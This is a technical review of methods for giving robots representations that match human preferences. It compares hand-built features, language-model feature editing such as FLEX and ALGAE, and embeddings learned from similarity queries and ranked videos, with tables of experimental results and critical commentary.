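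A *Bayesian network* represents uncertain quantities as nodes, with arrows showing which ones directly affect the probabilities of others. For the mug, arrows could run from "tilted" and "lid closed" to "spill". Engineers often draw the arrows by hand and estimate the probabilities from data. Also learning the arrows from data is much harder, because the number of possible networks grows so fast with the number of variables. Five variables allow 29,281 networks, and ten allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸. Programs therefore search only some of them, and Bobu and colleagues report that this scales poorly to real-world settings.

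All these graphs have the same weakness as a hand-written feature list, since someone must anticipate what belongs in them. The links add to the work because six objects form 15 pairs and thirty form 435, and each pair might have several relevant relations. Robots can learn knowledge graphs from large datasets or replace them with learned embeddings, but embeddings lose much of the readability that made graphs attractive.

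The survey didn't measure alignment for graphs, so its assessment of them rests on argument. Calculating ψ for a graph would first require turning it into a fixed-length list of numbers, even though the number of objects changes from desk to desk. The conversion can also lose detail. If "near" means within 20 centimetres, the link is the same at 2 centimetres as at 19, so no linear map can recover the exact distance.

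### Scores on the four desiderata

| | Feature sets | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete (D1) | Only if someone supplies every relevant feature, but people can add more later | Only if someone supplies every relevant node and link |
| Minimal (D2) | Good for a short list, since each feature adds one dimension | Weaker, since links can grow with the square of the number of objects |
| Easy to recover φ_H from (D3) | Easy with accurate features, hard if one is missing or noisy | Should be easy if complete and not too large, but the survey has no measurements |
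| Interpretable (D4) | High for written features, less certain for taught ones | High, unless an embedding replaces the graph |

These scores mostly follow the survey, which rates both types highly on interpretability. That rating seems too high for taught features. An engineer can read a formula for distance to the laptop, but a network labeled "distance to the laptop" may compute distance to a patch of desk, and the label would hide the mistake. Participants in the 2022 study could check their features in three-dimensional plots. This works when a feature depends only on where the robot's hand is, but a feature that also depends on the cup, the stove and the person would be much harder to plot.

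Teaching makes it easier to add a missing feature, but someone still has to notice that it is missing. The effort also grows with the number of features. If each feature takes ten guided movements to teach, a robot that needs ten features would require 100 movements before its owner could begin to show it how to weigh those features.

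## Can language models supply the features people care about?

Saying "don't spill coffee on my laptop" takes much less effort than guiding a robot's arm ten or more times to teach it about the laptop. A language model can turn the sentence into a feature that a program computes, and the robot can then learn from demonstrations how much the feature matters. In experiments, this works well for common preferences, such as keeping liquids away from electronics. It is less reliable for personal preferences, because the model fills in gaps in the person's instructions with what people usually want.

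### What a sentence adds to a demonstration

When a person demonstrates moving the mug around the laptop, the mug may also end up closer to a bowl and further from the window. Any of these could be the reason for the detour. The person's sentence mentions the laptop, and the word "spill" suggests that they are worried about liquid damage, a concern that would also apply to a phone.

Suppose a robot could track its distance to any of 32 objects, and the person cares about only one of them. Each time the person compares two options, the robot gets at most one bit of information, so it needs at least five comparisons to find the right object, which the person could name in a word.

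The instruction "don't spill coffee on my laptop" doesn't specify how long a detour is worth making. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* therefore uses language to choose the features, Φ, and demonstrations to learn their weights, θ. Earlier methods each use language to make one kind of change to a representation, such as removing, adding or broadening a feature.

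### Removing what doesn't matter

*Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to decide what a robot should ignore. The method, LGA, first converts the camera image into a list of objects and colours. GPT-4 then labels each item as relevant or irrelevant to the instruction, and a program blanks out everything in the image except the relevant items. For "bring me a fruit", an orange stays in the image and a drill is removed. The robot learns by imitation from the blanked image and never receives the instruction.

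The researchers tested LGA on 13 simulated tasks, such as picking up "something to drink water out of", in a world with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. With 10 to 50 demonstrations, LGA consistently outperformed standard imitation learning. They also asked 18 people to list the relevant features, both from scratch and by editing GPT-4's list. Policies based on GPT-4's lists performed about as well as policies based on handwritten lists, and the language-model versions took people significantly less time (p < 0.001).

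The simulator provided perfect outlines and descriptions of the objects. On a real four-legged robot, most failures happened because the captioning software detected an object but couldn't describe it. GPT-4 can only keep objects that are on its list, so it can't keep the laptop if the captioning software leaves it out.

Deleting inputs is also risky because the language model may delete the wrong ones. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, keep every input but penalise the reward for depending on those that the language model marks as irrelevant. Training minimises

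L_demo + μ · Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) · |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

L_demo measures how badly the reward r explains the demonstrations, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The mask m_j is 1 if the model marks input j as relevant and 0 otherwise. The state s⁽ʲ⁾ is s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to input j. The penalty goes up if this addition changes the reward when the model has marked input j as irrelevant.

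In the kitchen where the laptop always sits at the table's edge, any weights with w_a + w_b = 1 fit the data. Suppose the person says "stay away from the laptop" and the model marks the edge as irrelevant. Adding a random amount to *b* changes the score by |w_b|/2 on average, so the penalty disappears only when w_b = 0, which leaves w_a = 1. More demonstrations in the same kitchen could not have determined these weights. If the model marks the laptop as irrelevant by mistake, the same calculation gives w_a = 0. A few demonstrations with the laptop in the middle of the table can still outweigh the penalty, which would be impossible if the program had deleted the laptop input.

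In simulated tests where a robot arm hands over a mug, a method that used language without masks needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to perform comparably. Deleting inputs worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model.

Hwang and colleagues also tested vague commands such as "stay away". They gave a language model the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asked which command would explain the difference. Its suggestions included the right command 76.4% of the time. When the model worked from the vague commands, only 53% of the inputs it marked as relevant were relevant. Clarifying the commands raised this to 71%, though the share of relevant inputs the model identified fell from 91% to 88%. For the reward-learning tests, the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, but a robot in a home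 couldn't tell which round was most accurate.

### Adding what is missing

A mask can't help a robot that has no laptop feature. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, propose a method called ALGAE that adds features one at a time:

1. The robot learns weights for its current features from the demonstrations and plans the best path it can.
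2. A language model receives this path, the person's demonstration and a description of the task, and names one feature that explains the difference.
3. The model writes code to compute the feature, and the robot adds it to its list.
4. The robot learns new weights and plans again. If its path is still too far from the demonstration, the process repeats.

The person doesn't have to say anything. The demonstration shows that something is missing, and the language model supplies a likely explanation.

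The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated robot arm carrying coffee, with one feature missing at a time. The table shows the results after objects had moved, on a scale from 0 (the worst possible path) to 1 (the best).

| Missing feature | ALGAE | Language model lists all features at once | Language model also sets the weights | Learning from the raw state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the laptop | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
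| Height above the table | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Cup orientation | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Distance to the person | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

Peng and colleagues write that ALGAE outperformed the alternatives on every feature, but for distance to the person it only tied with the language model that set its own weights. Each result comes from three random seeds, so several of the other gaps are also uncertain, though the laptop result is much clearer.

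When the language model listed features without seeing a demonstration, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. In tests on a real robot, for example, it included distances to every object in the room. The model's common sense is more useful for explaining a particular difference in behaviour than for listing everything that might matter.

ALGAE's simulation also relied on the person's true features, which a home robot wouldn't know. It used them to compare the robot's path with the demonstration and decide when to stop adding features. A home robot would need another test, such as asking the person whether its behaviour looks right.

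### Broadening a feature

A robot that has learned to avoid laptops may still carry coffee over a phone. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) addresses this without changing the robot's features or reward. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with ordinary paths and writes a general intent, such as "avoid liquids near water-sensitive electronics". In a new kitchen, the model uses this intent to match each unfamiliar object either to one from training or to a "distractor" category. If it matches the phone to the laptop, the robot applies its laptop feature to the phone's position.

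The intent matters because objects can be alike in many ways. A scrubber looks like a paintbrush, and "toothbrush" sounds like "paintbrush", but someone packing for an art class would want modelling clay. In four simulated tasks with more than 50 unfamiliar objects, the researchers measured how often the reward selected the path the person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 7% on two simpler tasks and 20% on two harder ones. One of the other methods used the same language model without the inferred intent, and it often missed relevant objects.

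GIFT treats matched objects as interchangeable. If the person minds a wet laptop three times as much as a wet phone, the robot will still treat both as equally bad. Amin and colleagues also warn that the language model may be unpredictable in how broadly it states the intent. If it wrote "keep liquids away from valuables", the robot would avoid a diamond ring, which coffee wouldn't harm. The experiments gave GIFT text descriptions of the objects, which a real robot would have to produce from its cameras.

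### Three edits from one correction

FLEX, the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, combines all these changes. The robot carries out its best plan, the person watches and types a correction, and GPT-4o edits the features in a fixed order:

- **ADD.** GPT-4o checks whether the current features already cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new feature and writes code for it.
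- **GENERALIZE.** It works out the intent behind the correction and replaces any feature that is too narrow for it. The number of features stays the same.
- **MASK.** It checks each feature separately and removes the irrelevant ones.

Given the instruction "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds a laptop feature, broadens it to all electronics and removes the feature for a wooden bowl. Broadening comes after adding because a new feature may need it, and MASK runs last so that it evaluates each feature in its final form. The robot then learns new weights from demonstrations.

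The paper justifies this with Bayes' rule. If Φ* is the person's feature set, Φ is the robot's current one and ℓ is the correction, then

P(Φ* | Φ, ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | Φ*, Φ) · P(Φ* | Φ)

The paper assumes the last term is uniform, so no feature set is more likely than another before the person speaks. But GPT-4o proposes features directly instead of computing this formula, and its proposals depend heavily on what people commonly care about. So in practice FLEX has a strong prior, which explains why one sentence can be enough and why unusual preferences are difficult.

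The first experiment used a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where a robot had to avoid hazards such as a stove and a kettle while ignoring a fridge. Seven scenarios covered every combination of edits. One alternative, ALGAE, lists as many features as it can and then removes some. The other asks GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list in a single request. The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale.

| Edits needed | FLEX | ALGAE (adds only) | List everything, then remove | Single request |
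|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Generalise | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Remove | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Add and generalise | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Add and remove | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.99 |
| Remove and generalise | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| All three | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The researchers designed these scenarios to require particular edits, so methods without those edits predictably did worse. The comparison with a single request to GPT-4o is more informative, because the model could make any edit. Its scores varied widely, which suggests that breaking the task into steps helps. The environment descriptions also made generalising easier, since they labelled the stove and kettle as heat sources.

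The researchers tested each operation separately on 105 trials. ADD gave the wrong result 8.6% of the time, GENERALIZE 5.7% and MASK 3.8%. If these errors were independent, all three operations would be right for about 83% of corrections. This is compatible with the high scores in the table, because a robot can still behave well after a wrong edit and the person can correct it later. But after several corrections, a robot's feature list could often contain a mistake.

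The generated code can also compute the wrong quantity. The prompts tell GPT-4o to average over all objects of the relevant type, and the example code for the arm measures closeness as 0.4 metres minus the distance, or zero beyond that. A mug 0.1 metres from a laptop would have a closeness of 0.3. Adding a phone more than 0.4 metres from the mug would lower the average for electronics to 0.15. With the same weight, the penalty for being near the laptop would halve. Adding up the values or taking the largest one would avoid this.

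### When good behaviour hides a missing feature

The second experiment used a simulated seven-jointed arm that received five corrections in a row. In the coffee version, the researchers describe the following sequence:

1. The person sees only a bowl and mistakenly says "Go near the bowl", so the robot adds an irrelevant feature.
2. A laptop appears, and the person says "Don't spill on my laptop".
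3. The bowl now overlaps with the laptop, and the bowl feature pulls the mug towards both. The person tells the robot to ignore the bowl.
4. A phone overlaps with the laptop. The robot avoids both, so the person is satisfied, although the robot has no feature for the phone.
5. Someone removes the laptop, and the robot carries coffee over the phone. The person says "Don't spill on my phone too", and the robot broadens its laptop feature to electronics.

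At the fourth stage, nobody could tell from watching the robot that its representation was wrong, but someone reading its feature list could have noticed that the phone was missing from it.

Similar sequences used a lit candle near flammable objects and a bowling ball near fragile ones. FLEX learned the true reward after one or two corrections and continued to perform well on earlier and later stages. It sometimes generalised before the phone disappeared. The other methods needed more corrections and got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

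### What the user study found

The researchers then asked 12 people, five of them with little or no experience of robots, to correct the simulated arm. Each person used FLEX, ALGAE and the method that lists everything and then removes features, giving five typed corrections with each. They rated every method on a scale from 1 to 7. FLEX had the highest average for all five ratings, but not all the differences were statistically significant:

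| Rating | FLEX against ALGAE | FLEX against listing and removing |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Higher (p = 0.035) | Not significant |
| Understanding of intent | Higher (p = 0.006) | Higher (p = 0.031) |
| No unintended changes | Higher (p = 0.047) | Not significant (p = 0.074) |
| Ease of use | Not significant | Not significant |
| Collaboration | Not significant | Not significant |

The researchers assigned participants a goal for each task, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and showed them a path that achieved it. Participants then described how the robot's path differed from that one. A robot's owner at home has no ideal path to look at and may not know what they want until something goes wrong. The assigned goals were also widely shared preferences, which are the easiest kind for a language model to guess.

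The participants watched a simulation because some of the other methods made the arm move erratically. The researchers later combined the typed corrections with expert demonstrations from a real arm, and FLEX still learned the intended reward. This result is decent evidence that the method can handle ordinary people's wording, but nobody has yet tested the whole process with a person correcting a physical robot.

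### Unusual preferences

Suppose someone says "keep the coffee away from my laptop" because the laptop is new, but they don't care about the old phone beside it. FLEX would probably broaden the feature to electronics, and the robot would make needless detours around the phone. Demonstrations couldn't fix this by changing the weight, because the laptop and the phone now share the same weight. FLEX has no operation for narrowing a feature. The person might get the robot to remove the broad feature and add a laptop feature, but ADD could treat the laptop as already covered by "electronics".

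Such preferences may be fairly common, judging by how much people's views on sharp utensils varied in Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' study. The FLEX paper acknowledges that the method breaks down for personal or counterintuitive preferences. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, the 2024 model used in the FLEX experiments, but they still can't identify this particular phone as worthless unless someone tells them.

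*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring preferences that an instruction leaves out. If someone behaves differently in two scenes for no stated reason, a language model lists possible explanations and gives each a probability. For example, a person who takes a detour while throwing away a can may be avoiding electronics. If no explanation stands out, as with "pick up my favorite object", the robot asks the person. But the model may give a wrong explanation a high probability, so someone with an unusual reason for a common-looking detour might never be asked.

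Some preferences are also hard to put into words. FLEX works with rigid objects that move slowly, and fast movement or soft materials may require other kinds of feedback, according to the paper. FLEX also ignores what a correction implies about weights, so "stay *even further* away from the laptop" does not directly change how much weight the robot gives to its distance from the laptop.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* proposes that people correct the robot by moving an object instead of describing the problem. Pushing the robot's arm changes many features at once, but if the person moves a laptop while the robot's path stays the same, only the laptop's position can explain the edit. Moving objects also lets people express preferences about how objects relate to one another, which they can't do by moving the arm.

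### Does alignment still cost more human effort?

Listing or teaching features by hand can improve alignment, but it takes human effort. Language eases this trade-off if effort is measured by the user's time. LGA saved people time without making the policies noticeably worse. FLEX can add a feature after one sentence, although nobody has compared it directly with feature traces.

Some of the effort has moved from the user to other people. Engineers wrote the prompts and example code, and labelled objects as "electronic" or "fragile". Experts provided demonstrations. The language model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, though many robots can use the same model. The user still has to watch the robot for mistakes, unless it can identify features that the demonstrations leave unclear and ask about them.

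The FLEX study doesn't show that people found the method easier to use. Everyone gave five corrections with each method, so effort could not differ much between them. A better test would let people stop when they were satisfied and count their corrections. I expect language to reduce the work substantially for widely shared preferences. For personal ones, the user has to explain what the model got wrong, which could undo much of that reduction.

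### How language-built features score

| Desideratum | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Complete (D1) | Good for common concerns that people can put into words. Personal concerns may be missing until the person mentions them. |
| Minimal (D2) | Good if the method removes features as well as adding them. Asking a language model to list everything relevant gives poor results. |
| Easy to recover φ_H from (D3) | Probably good when the generated code is right, since each feature is a single number. None of these experiments measured recovery error. |
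| Interpretable (D4) | High, because features have names and readable code. The name may still not match what the code computes. |

The assessment for D3 is the least certain. The experiments measured whether the learned reward led to good paths or ranked the better of two paths higher, and a robot can do well on both measures without representing everything the person cares about, as the fourth stage of the coffee sequence shows. Interpretability also depends on the reader. An ordinary user can see that "distance to electronics" is on the list but probably wouldn't notice that the code takes an average.

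## Can a robot learn an aligned embedding from human judgements?

People can often see that two movements are alike without being able to say why. Someone watching a robot carry a mug might pair two paths because both keep clear of a laptop, even if they pass it on different sides. A robot can learn an embedding from such judgements. In simulation, this embedding predicts the person's features better than one trained without human input. The gains with real people are smaller, and a good embedding may require hundreds of judgements.

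### Embeddings trained without people

Self-supervised embeddings need no human labels, but they can miss whatever their proxy tasks don't require. As in the earlier examples, an embedding trained by reconstruction can leave out the coffee in the mug, and one trained to predict motion can leave out the laptop. The other proxy tasks in Bobu and colleagues' survey have similar gaps. For example, to infer which action connects two observations, a network must represent the arm but not a laptop lying on the desk.

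Contrastive learning makes two altered copies of an image, such as by cropping or recolouring it, and trains the network to give the copies similar embeddings and to place the embeddings of other images farther away. By choosing the alterations, the designer decides which differences don't matter. If the copies differ in colour, the network may learn to treat black coffee and clear water alike. If cropping sometimes removes a laptop at the edge of the picture, the network may learn to ignore the laptop.

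Temporal objectives use the order of frames in a video. One version, temporal cycle-consistency, matches a frame from one video to the most similar frame in a second video, then matches that frame back to the most similar frame in the first. The network is trained to return to the original frame. This teaches it how far a task has progressed, so it may represent two mugs halfway across the desk similarly even if one is above the laptop.

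Tian and colleagues saw this failure in a simulated task where the person wants a robot to push two objects to a goal together. The temporal embedding also rewarded pushing one object at a time, because this too made the scene look more like the goal. In a simpler version of the task, without the preference for keeping the objects together, the temporal method had about the same final success rate as the researchers' own method. A temporal embedding can therefore be good enough when the person cares only about progress.

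### Why images alone can't identify the features

Some self-supervised methods aim for a *disentangled* embedding, in which each entry corresponds to one underlying factor, such as the mug's tilt. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proves that the data alone can't guarantee this. If the true factors are independent, there are infinitely many ways to mix them into new entries that each depend on every factor but together have exactly the same distribution as the factors.

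Suppose tilt z₁ and distance to the laptop z₂ are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Now mix them:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The joint density of the original factors depends only on z₁² + z₂², which equals u₁² + u₂², so the mixed factors are also independent and normal. A network that generates images from (z₁, z₂) can be changed to generate the same images from (u₁, u₂) by undoing the mix first. Both versions fit every image equally well, so more images wouldn't help tell them apart.

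This mix doesn't lower the alignment score ψ, because a linear map can undo it. Other mixes do lower it, such as one that rotates each point (z₁, z₂) around the origin by r² radians, where r is the point's distance from the origin. All points with the same r turn by the same angle, so the distribution stays the same, and a suitable network can still reverse the twist and draw the same images. But the best linear map from the twisted factors back to tilt and distance recovers only 4% of their variation.

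The proof shows that bad solutions exist, but not how often training finds them. Training is more likely to reach some solutions than others, and a designer can choose an architecture whose biases suit the task. Locatello and colleagues conclude that disentanglement needs either such biases or some supervision. Bobu and colleagues are more pessimistic in their survey, and attribute most matches between human concepts and factors learned without supervision to spurious correlations.

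### Asking which two paths are alike

*SIRL* (Bobu, Liu et al., 2023) gets its supervision from *similarity queries*, in which the robot shows a person three paths and asks which two are most alike. The question is relative because people find it hard to say whether two paths are similar without a third for comparison. Each query has three possible answers, so it gives at most 1.58 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two paths.

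The main argument for similarity queries is that the features people care about change less often than their preferences. Someone may want their favourite mug carried low one day, so that it survives a fall, and high the next, because steam from a hot meal is interfering with the robot's sensors. A preference about a single task also provides little information about features that are irrelevant to that task, whereas a similarity judgement can draw on everything the person tends to notice.

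The method trains a network φ to place similar paths close together. For two paths, let d be the squared distance between their embeddings. The *triplet loss* for an anchor A, a similar path P and a dissimilar path N is

L(A, P, N) = max(d(A, P) − d(A, N) + α, 0)

The loss is zero when the dissimilar path is further from the anchor than the similar path by at least the margin α. The person never picks an anchor, so the method adds two losses, each using a different one of the two similar paths as the anchor.

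For example, suppose α is 1 and the squared distance between the two similar paths is 0.5. The third path's squared distance is 2 from one of them and 1.2 from the other. The first loss is zero, since 0.5 − 2 + 1 is negative, and the second is 0.5 − 1.2 + 1 = 0.3. Training reduces the second loss by moving the similar pair closer together and the third path farther away. Giving every path the same embedding wouldn't avoid the loss, because each answer would then have a total loss of 2.

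To learn a reward, the robot adds new layers on top of the embedding and uses the Bradley-Terry model to train them on comparisons. A new user or task needs new comparisons but no new similarity queries.

### Results with simulated people

Bobu, Liu and colleagues tested SIRL in two simulated worlds:

| | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A 5-by-5 grid with a laptop and two obstacles | A seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a person |
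| Length of a path | 9 states | 21 states |
| Numbers describing a path | 19 | 2,037 |
| True features | Distance to each of the three objects, and the angle at the end | Distance to the table, uprightness, horizontal distance to the laptop, and distance to the person |

A program answered the queries by picking the two paths whose four true features were closest. The robot never saw these features. Each embedding had six entries.

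The researchers used two measures. For *feature prediction error*, they froze the embedding, fitted a linear model that predicts the four features, and measured its average squared error on new paths. This is close to the recovery error in ψ, but with normalised features. For *test preference accuracy*, they learned 20 random rewards on top of each embedding, using 10 to 190 comparisons per reward, and checked how often each one correctly predicted new choices.

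The experiments compared SIRL with a variational autoencoder, which compresses and reconstructs each path, with networks trained to predict the preferences of 1, 10 or 50 simulated people, and with a network that had random initial weights. SIRL and the preference-trained networks received the same number of answers, which ranged from 100 to 1,000.

With enough similarity queries, SIRL predicted the true features best in both worlds, and the rewards built on it were the most accurate. The arm needed more data than the grid. With 100 queries, rewards learned on SIRL's embedding of the arm were no better than chance, and SIRL beat the other methods only in the tests with 500 and 1,000 queries. Pretraining SIRL to reconstruct paths helped in the grid but hurt with the arm, where it gave SIRL a poor starting point.

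Surprisingly, the random network often did better than the ones trained on preferences. The set-up may partly explain this. The researchers let reward learning adjust every network except SIRL's because this gave each method its best results. The random network was therefore learning each reward from scratch. The preference-trained networks started with features that happened to correlate with the rewards they had seen, and a small number of new comparisons may not have been enough to correct them. Spreading the answers over more people didn't reliably help. With 1,000 answers from 50 people, each person contributed only 20, and in the grid the network trained on these answers predicted the true features worse than the random network did.

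When Bobu and colleagues re-plotted the arm data with ψ for their survey, the autoencoder's embedding scored about the same as the raw input or slightly worse. The embedding has only six entries, so at λ = 0.0001 its length penalty is 0.0006, while the penalty for the 2,037 raw numbers would be about 0.2. Since the embedding scored no better despite its smaller penalty, the autoencoder must have lost information that a linear model could have found in the raw input.

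The simulated person was an ideal teacher for this method because it measured similarity as a distance between features, as the triplet loss assumes. Real people may not compare paths this way.

### Results with real people

Ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, then answered queries about the simulated arm. The researchers reduced the true features to two, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the robot learned one embedding from all 1,000 answers. Each participant then answered 100 comparison queries based on an assigned scenario. In one scenario, smoke in the kitchen requires the robot to stay high above the table.

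The embedding was about twice as good as a random one at predicting the two features (p < 0.0001). It also made the learned rewards more accurate (p = 0.025), but the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. An embedding trained on nine people's answers worked about as well for the tenth (p = 0.043), so a new user may not have to answer any similarity queries.

The researchers told participants which two features mattered before the queries began. They acknowledge that this came close to engineering the representation the robot was supposed to discover. The study is therefore decent evidence that people can communicate two known features through similarity judgements, but little evidence that a robot can discover a concern nobody has mentioned.

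Some participants found it hard to trade off the two features. Suppose path A keeps the mug upright but passes over the laptop, path B keeps it upright and avoids the laptop, and path C avoids the laptop but tips the mug. A and B differ only in the laptop feature, and B and C differ only in tilt. To choose the more similar pair, the person has to decide which difference matters less. Their answer then depends on their preferences, which similarity queries were meant to avoid.

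Bobu, Liu and colleagues suggest improving the queries as the robot learns, so that later ones focus on particular features. If three paths differ only in their distance to the laptop, the person doesn't have to weigh that distance against other features. They also note that the interface was sometimes misleading, because paths in three dimensions can look more or less alike depending on the viewing angle. People took longer to answer some queries than others, and a robot could perhaps give less weight to the slow answers.

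### Learning from ranked videos

SIRL's robot receives exact positions, but a home robot has to work from camera images. Tian and colleagues' method, RAPL, learns from videos that a person ranks from best to worst. It starts with a network trained to classify photographs and adjusts only the last layer, which turns each frame into 32 numbers. If A is the best of three videos and C is the worst, training makes B more likely to count as closer to A than C is:

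P(B closer to A) = exp(−d(A, B)) / (exp(−d(A, B)) + exp(−d(A, C)))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with negative distances in place of rewards.

To measure the distance between two videos, RAPL uses *optimal transport*, which finds the cheapest way to match the frames of one to the frames of the other. Suppose each video has two frames, and matching a robot frame to an expert frame costs the following:

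| | Expert frame 1 | Expert frame 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot frame 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Robot frame 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Each frame carries half the weight of its video. Matching the two first frames and the two second frames has a total cost of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, while the opposite matching has a cost of 0.85, so the method uses the lower-cost matching. The robot's rewards for its two frames are then −0.05 and −0.10. In practice, RAPL solves a slightly smoothed version of this problem, which is faster for long videos.

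The matching ignores the order of the frames, and the network embeds each frame separately. A video of the robot bringing a mug would therefore be at zero distance from the same video played backwards, in which the robot takes the mug away. This may not matter for pushing objects to a goal, but it would matter for a task that depends on the direction of movement.

In the main simulated task, where an arm had to push two objects together, the robot learned its embedding from 150 rankings. A policy trained on RAPL's reward succeeded about 70% of the time, roughly as often as one trained on the true reward. No policy trained on the other learned rewards succeeded much more than 10% of the time. With only 25 rankings, RAPL still reached about 45%.

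The researchers also measured how well each reward ranked the moments within a video, using the rank correlation with the true reward:

| Reward | Pushing objects together | With distracting objects | On a different robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Learned directly from preferences | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Masked reconstruction | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Masked reconstruction, adapted to the task's images | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
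| Photograph classification | −0.09 | −0.02 | 0.12 |
| R3M, trained on videos of people | 0.03 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

The methods in the last four rows use the same optimal-transport reward as RAPL but with a different embedding, so the embedding probably explains most of those gaps. R3M, for example, learns from the order of video frames and from language descriptions, but not from any data about what this user wants.

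The comparison with direct reward learning is harder to interpret, because RAPL compared the robot's behaviour with ten expert demonstrations that the direct method didn't have. Some of RAPL's advantage may come from those demonstrations. Doubling the direct method's data to 300 comparisons improved its policy only slightly. All the policies received the true positions of the objects, and only the rewards depended on images.

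### Concepts or just value?

These experiments simulated people with programs that ranked the videos by their true reward. An embedding can match such rankings without containing any of the person's features. Suppose each video is a single frame, and the embedding is one number, equal to the frame's reward. If A has a higher reward than B, and B has a higher reward than C, then B is closer to A than C is. This holds for every ranked triplet, so the embedding would answer every query correctly.

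RAPL's embedding has 32 numbers and keeps much of what the original network computes, so it probably contains more than the reward. The experiments don't show how much more, because none of them used an embedding from one task to learn a different reward. The SIRL experiments did this with 20 rewards.

The embedding did transfer to a different robot in the experiments. After training on videos of one arm, it supplied the reward for another, with a success rate close to that achieved with the true reward. In a simpler environment, switching from a short stick to a longer one raised the success rate for pushing objects together from about 60% to 80%, because the longer stick was better suited to the task. The embedding had evidently become insensitive to the robot's appearance, as it would need to be whether it represented a set of concepts or a good estimate of value.

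### Twenty rankings on a real robot

In *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback*, Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested RAPL on a real robot arm, using rankings from real people. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle, hold a bag of chips by the edges, and pick up a fork by the handle before placing it gently in a bowl. For each task, the researchers trained a diffusion policy on 100 demonstrations that showed several ways of doing it, some of which the user disliked.

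The user then ranked 20 sets of videos per task. RAPL learned a reward from these rankings and used it to produce 200 artificial ones. The researchers then adjusted the policy with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred movements more likely and the others less likely without a simulator. The user judged the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 new arrangements of each task. The table shows the share judged good.

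| Source of rankings | Cup | Fork | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 labelled by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Direct reward learning, from 20 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Direct reward learning, from 60 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Temporal cycle-consistency | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Averaged over the three tasks, RAPL and the 100 hand-labelled rankings both score 0.67, which is the basis for the paper's claim that RAPL needs a fifth of the human data. The saving is useful, since collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day. But with 15 trials, a score of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the test can't distinguish RAPL from the hand-labelled rankings on any single task, or from the temporal method on the chips. RAPL's improvement over the original policy is much clearer for the cup.

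The original policy already picked up the cup acceptably about a fifth of the time, and training on the rankings made it do so more often. If none of the 100 demonstrations had shown the robot using the handle, ranking the policy's own attempts would probably not have taught it to do so. The study tested each embedding only on the task it was trained for, so it doesn't show whether RAPL learns concepts that carry over to other tasks.

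### Learning from what people choose to explore

Similarity queries and rankings both take up people's time. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) instead gets its triplets from choices that people already make while designing a robot's signals. Each user sees a set of possible trajectories, explores some and ignores the rest. The method assumes that the trajectories a user explored have something in common, and that the ignored ones do too.

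At each training step, the algorithm chooses one user's data. With 50% probability, it draws the anchor and the similar example from the trajectories the user explored, and the dissimilar example from those the user ignored. Otherwise, it does the reverse. A user who explored 5 trajectories and ignored 20 would provide 1,150 different triplets without answering any questions. But these triplets all come from 25 decisions, so they contain far less information than 1,150 separate answers.

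The assumption is also weaker for the ignored trajectories. A user might ignore one movement because it is too fast and another because it is too slow, and the algorithm would still move their embeddings closer together. Data from many users could reduce this problem if other users explored one of the two movements and ignored the other.

### Comparing embeddings with a person's

Feature prediction error works only when researchers know the true features. Tucker, Zhou and Shah propose two measures in *Latent Space Alignment Using Adversarially Guided Self-Play* for agents that encode an input as a vector and then classify it. One of them, *semantic alignment*, compares the vectors themselves. It is the negative of the average squared distance between the two agents' vectors for the same input, divided by the average for all pairs of inputs. Identical encoders score 0.

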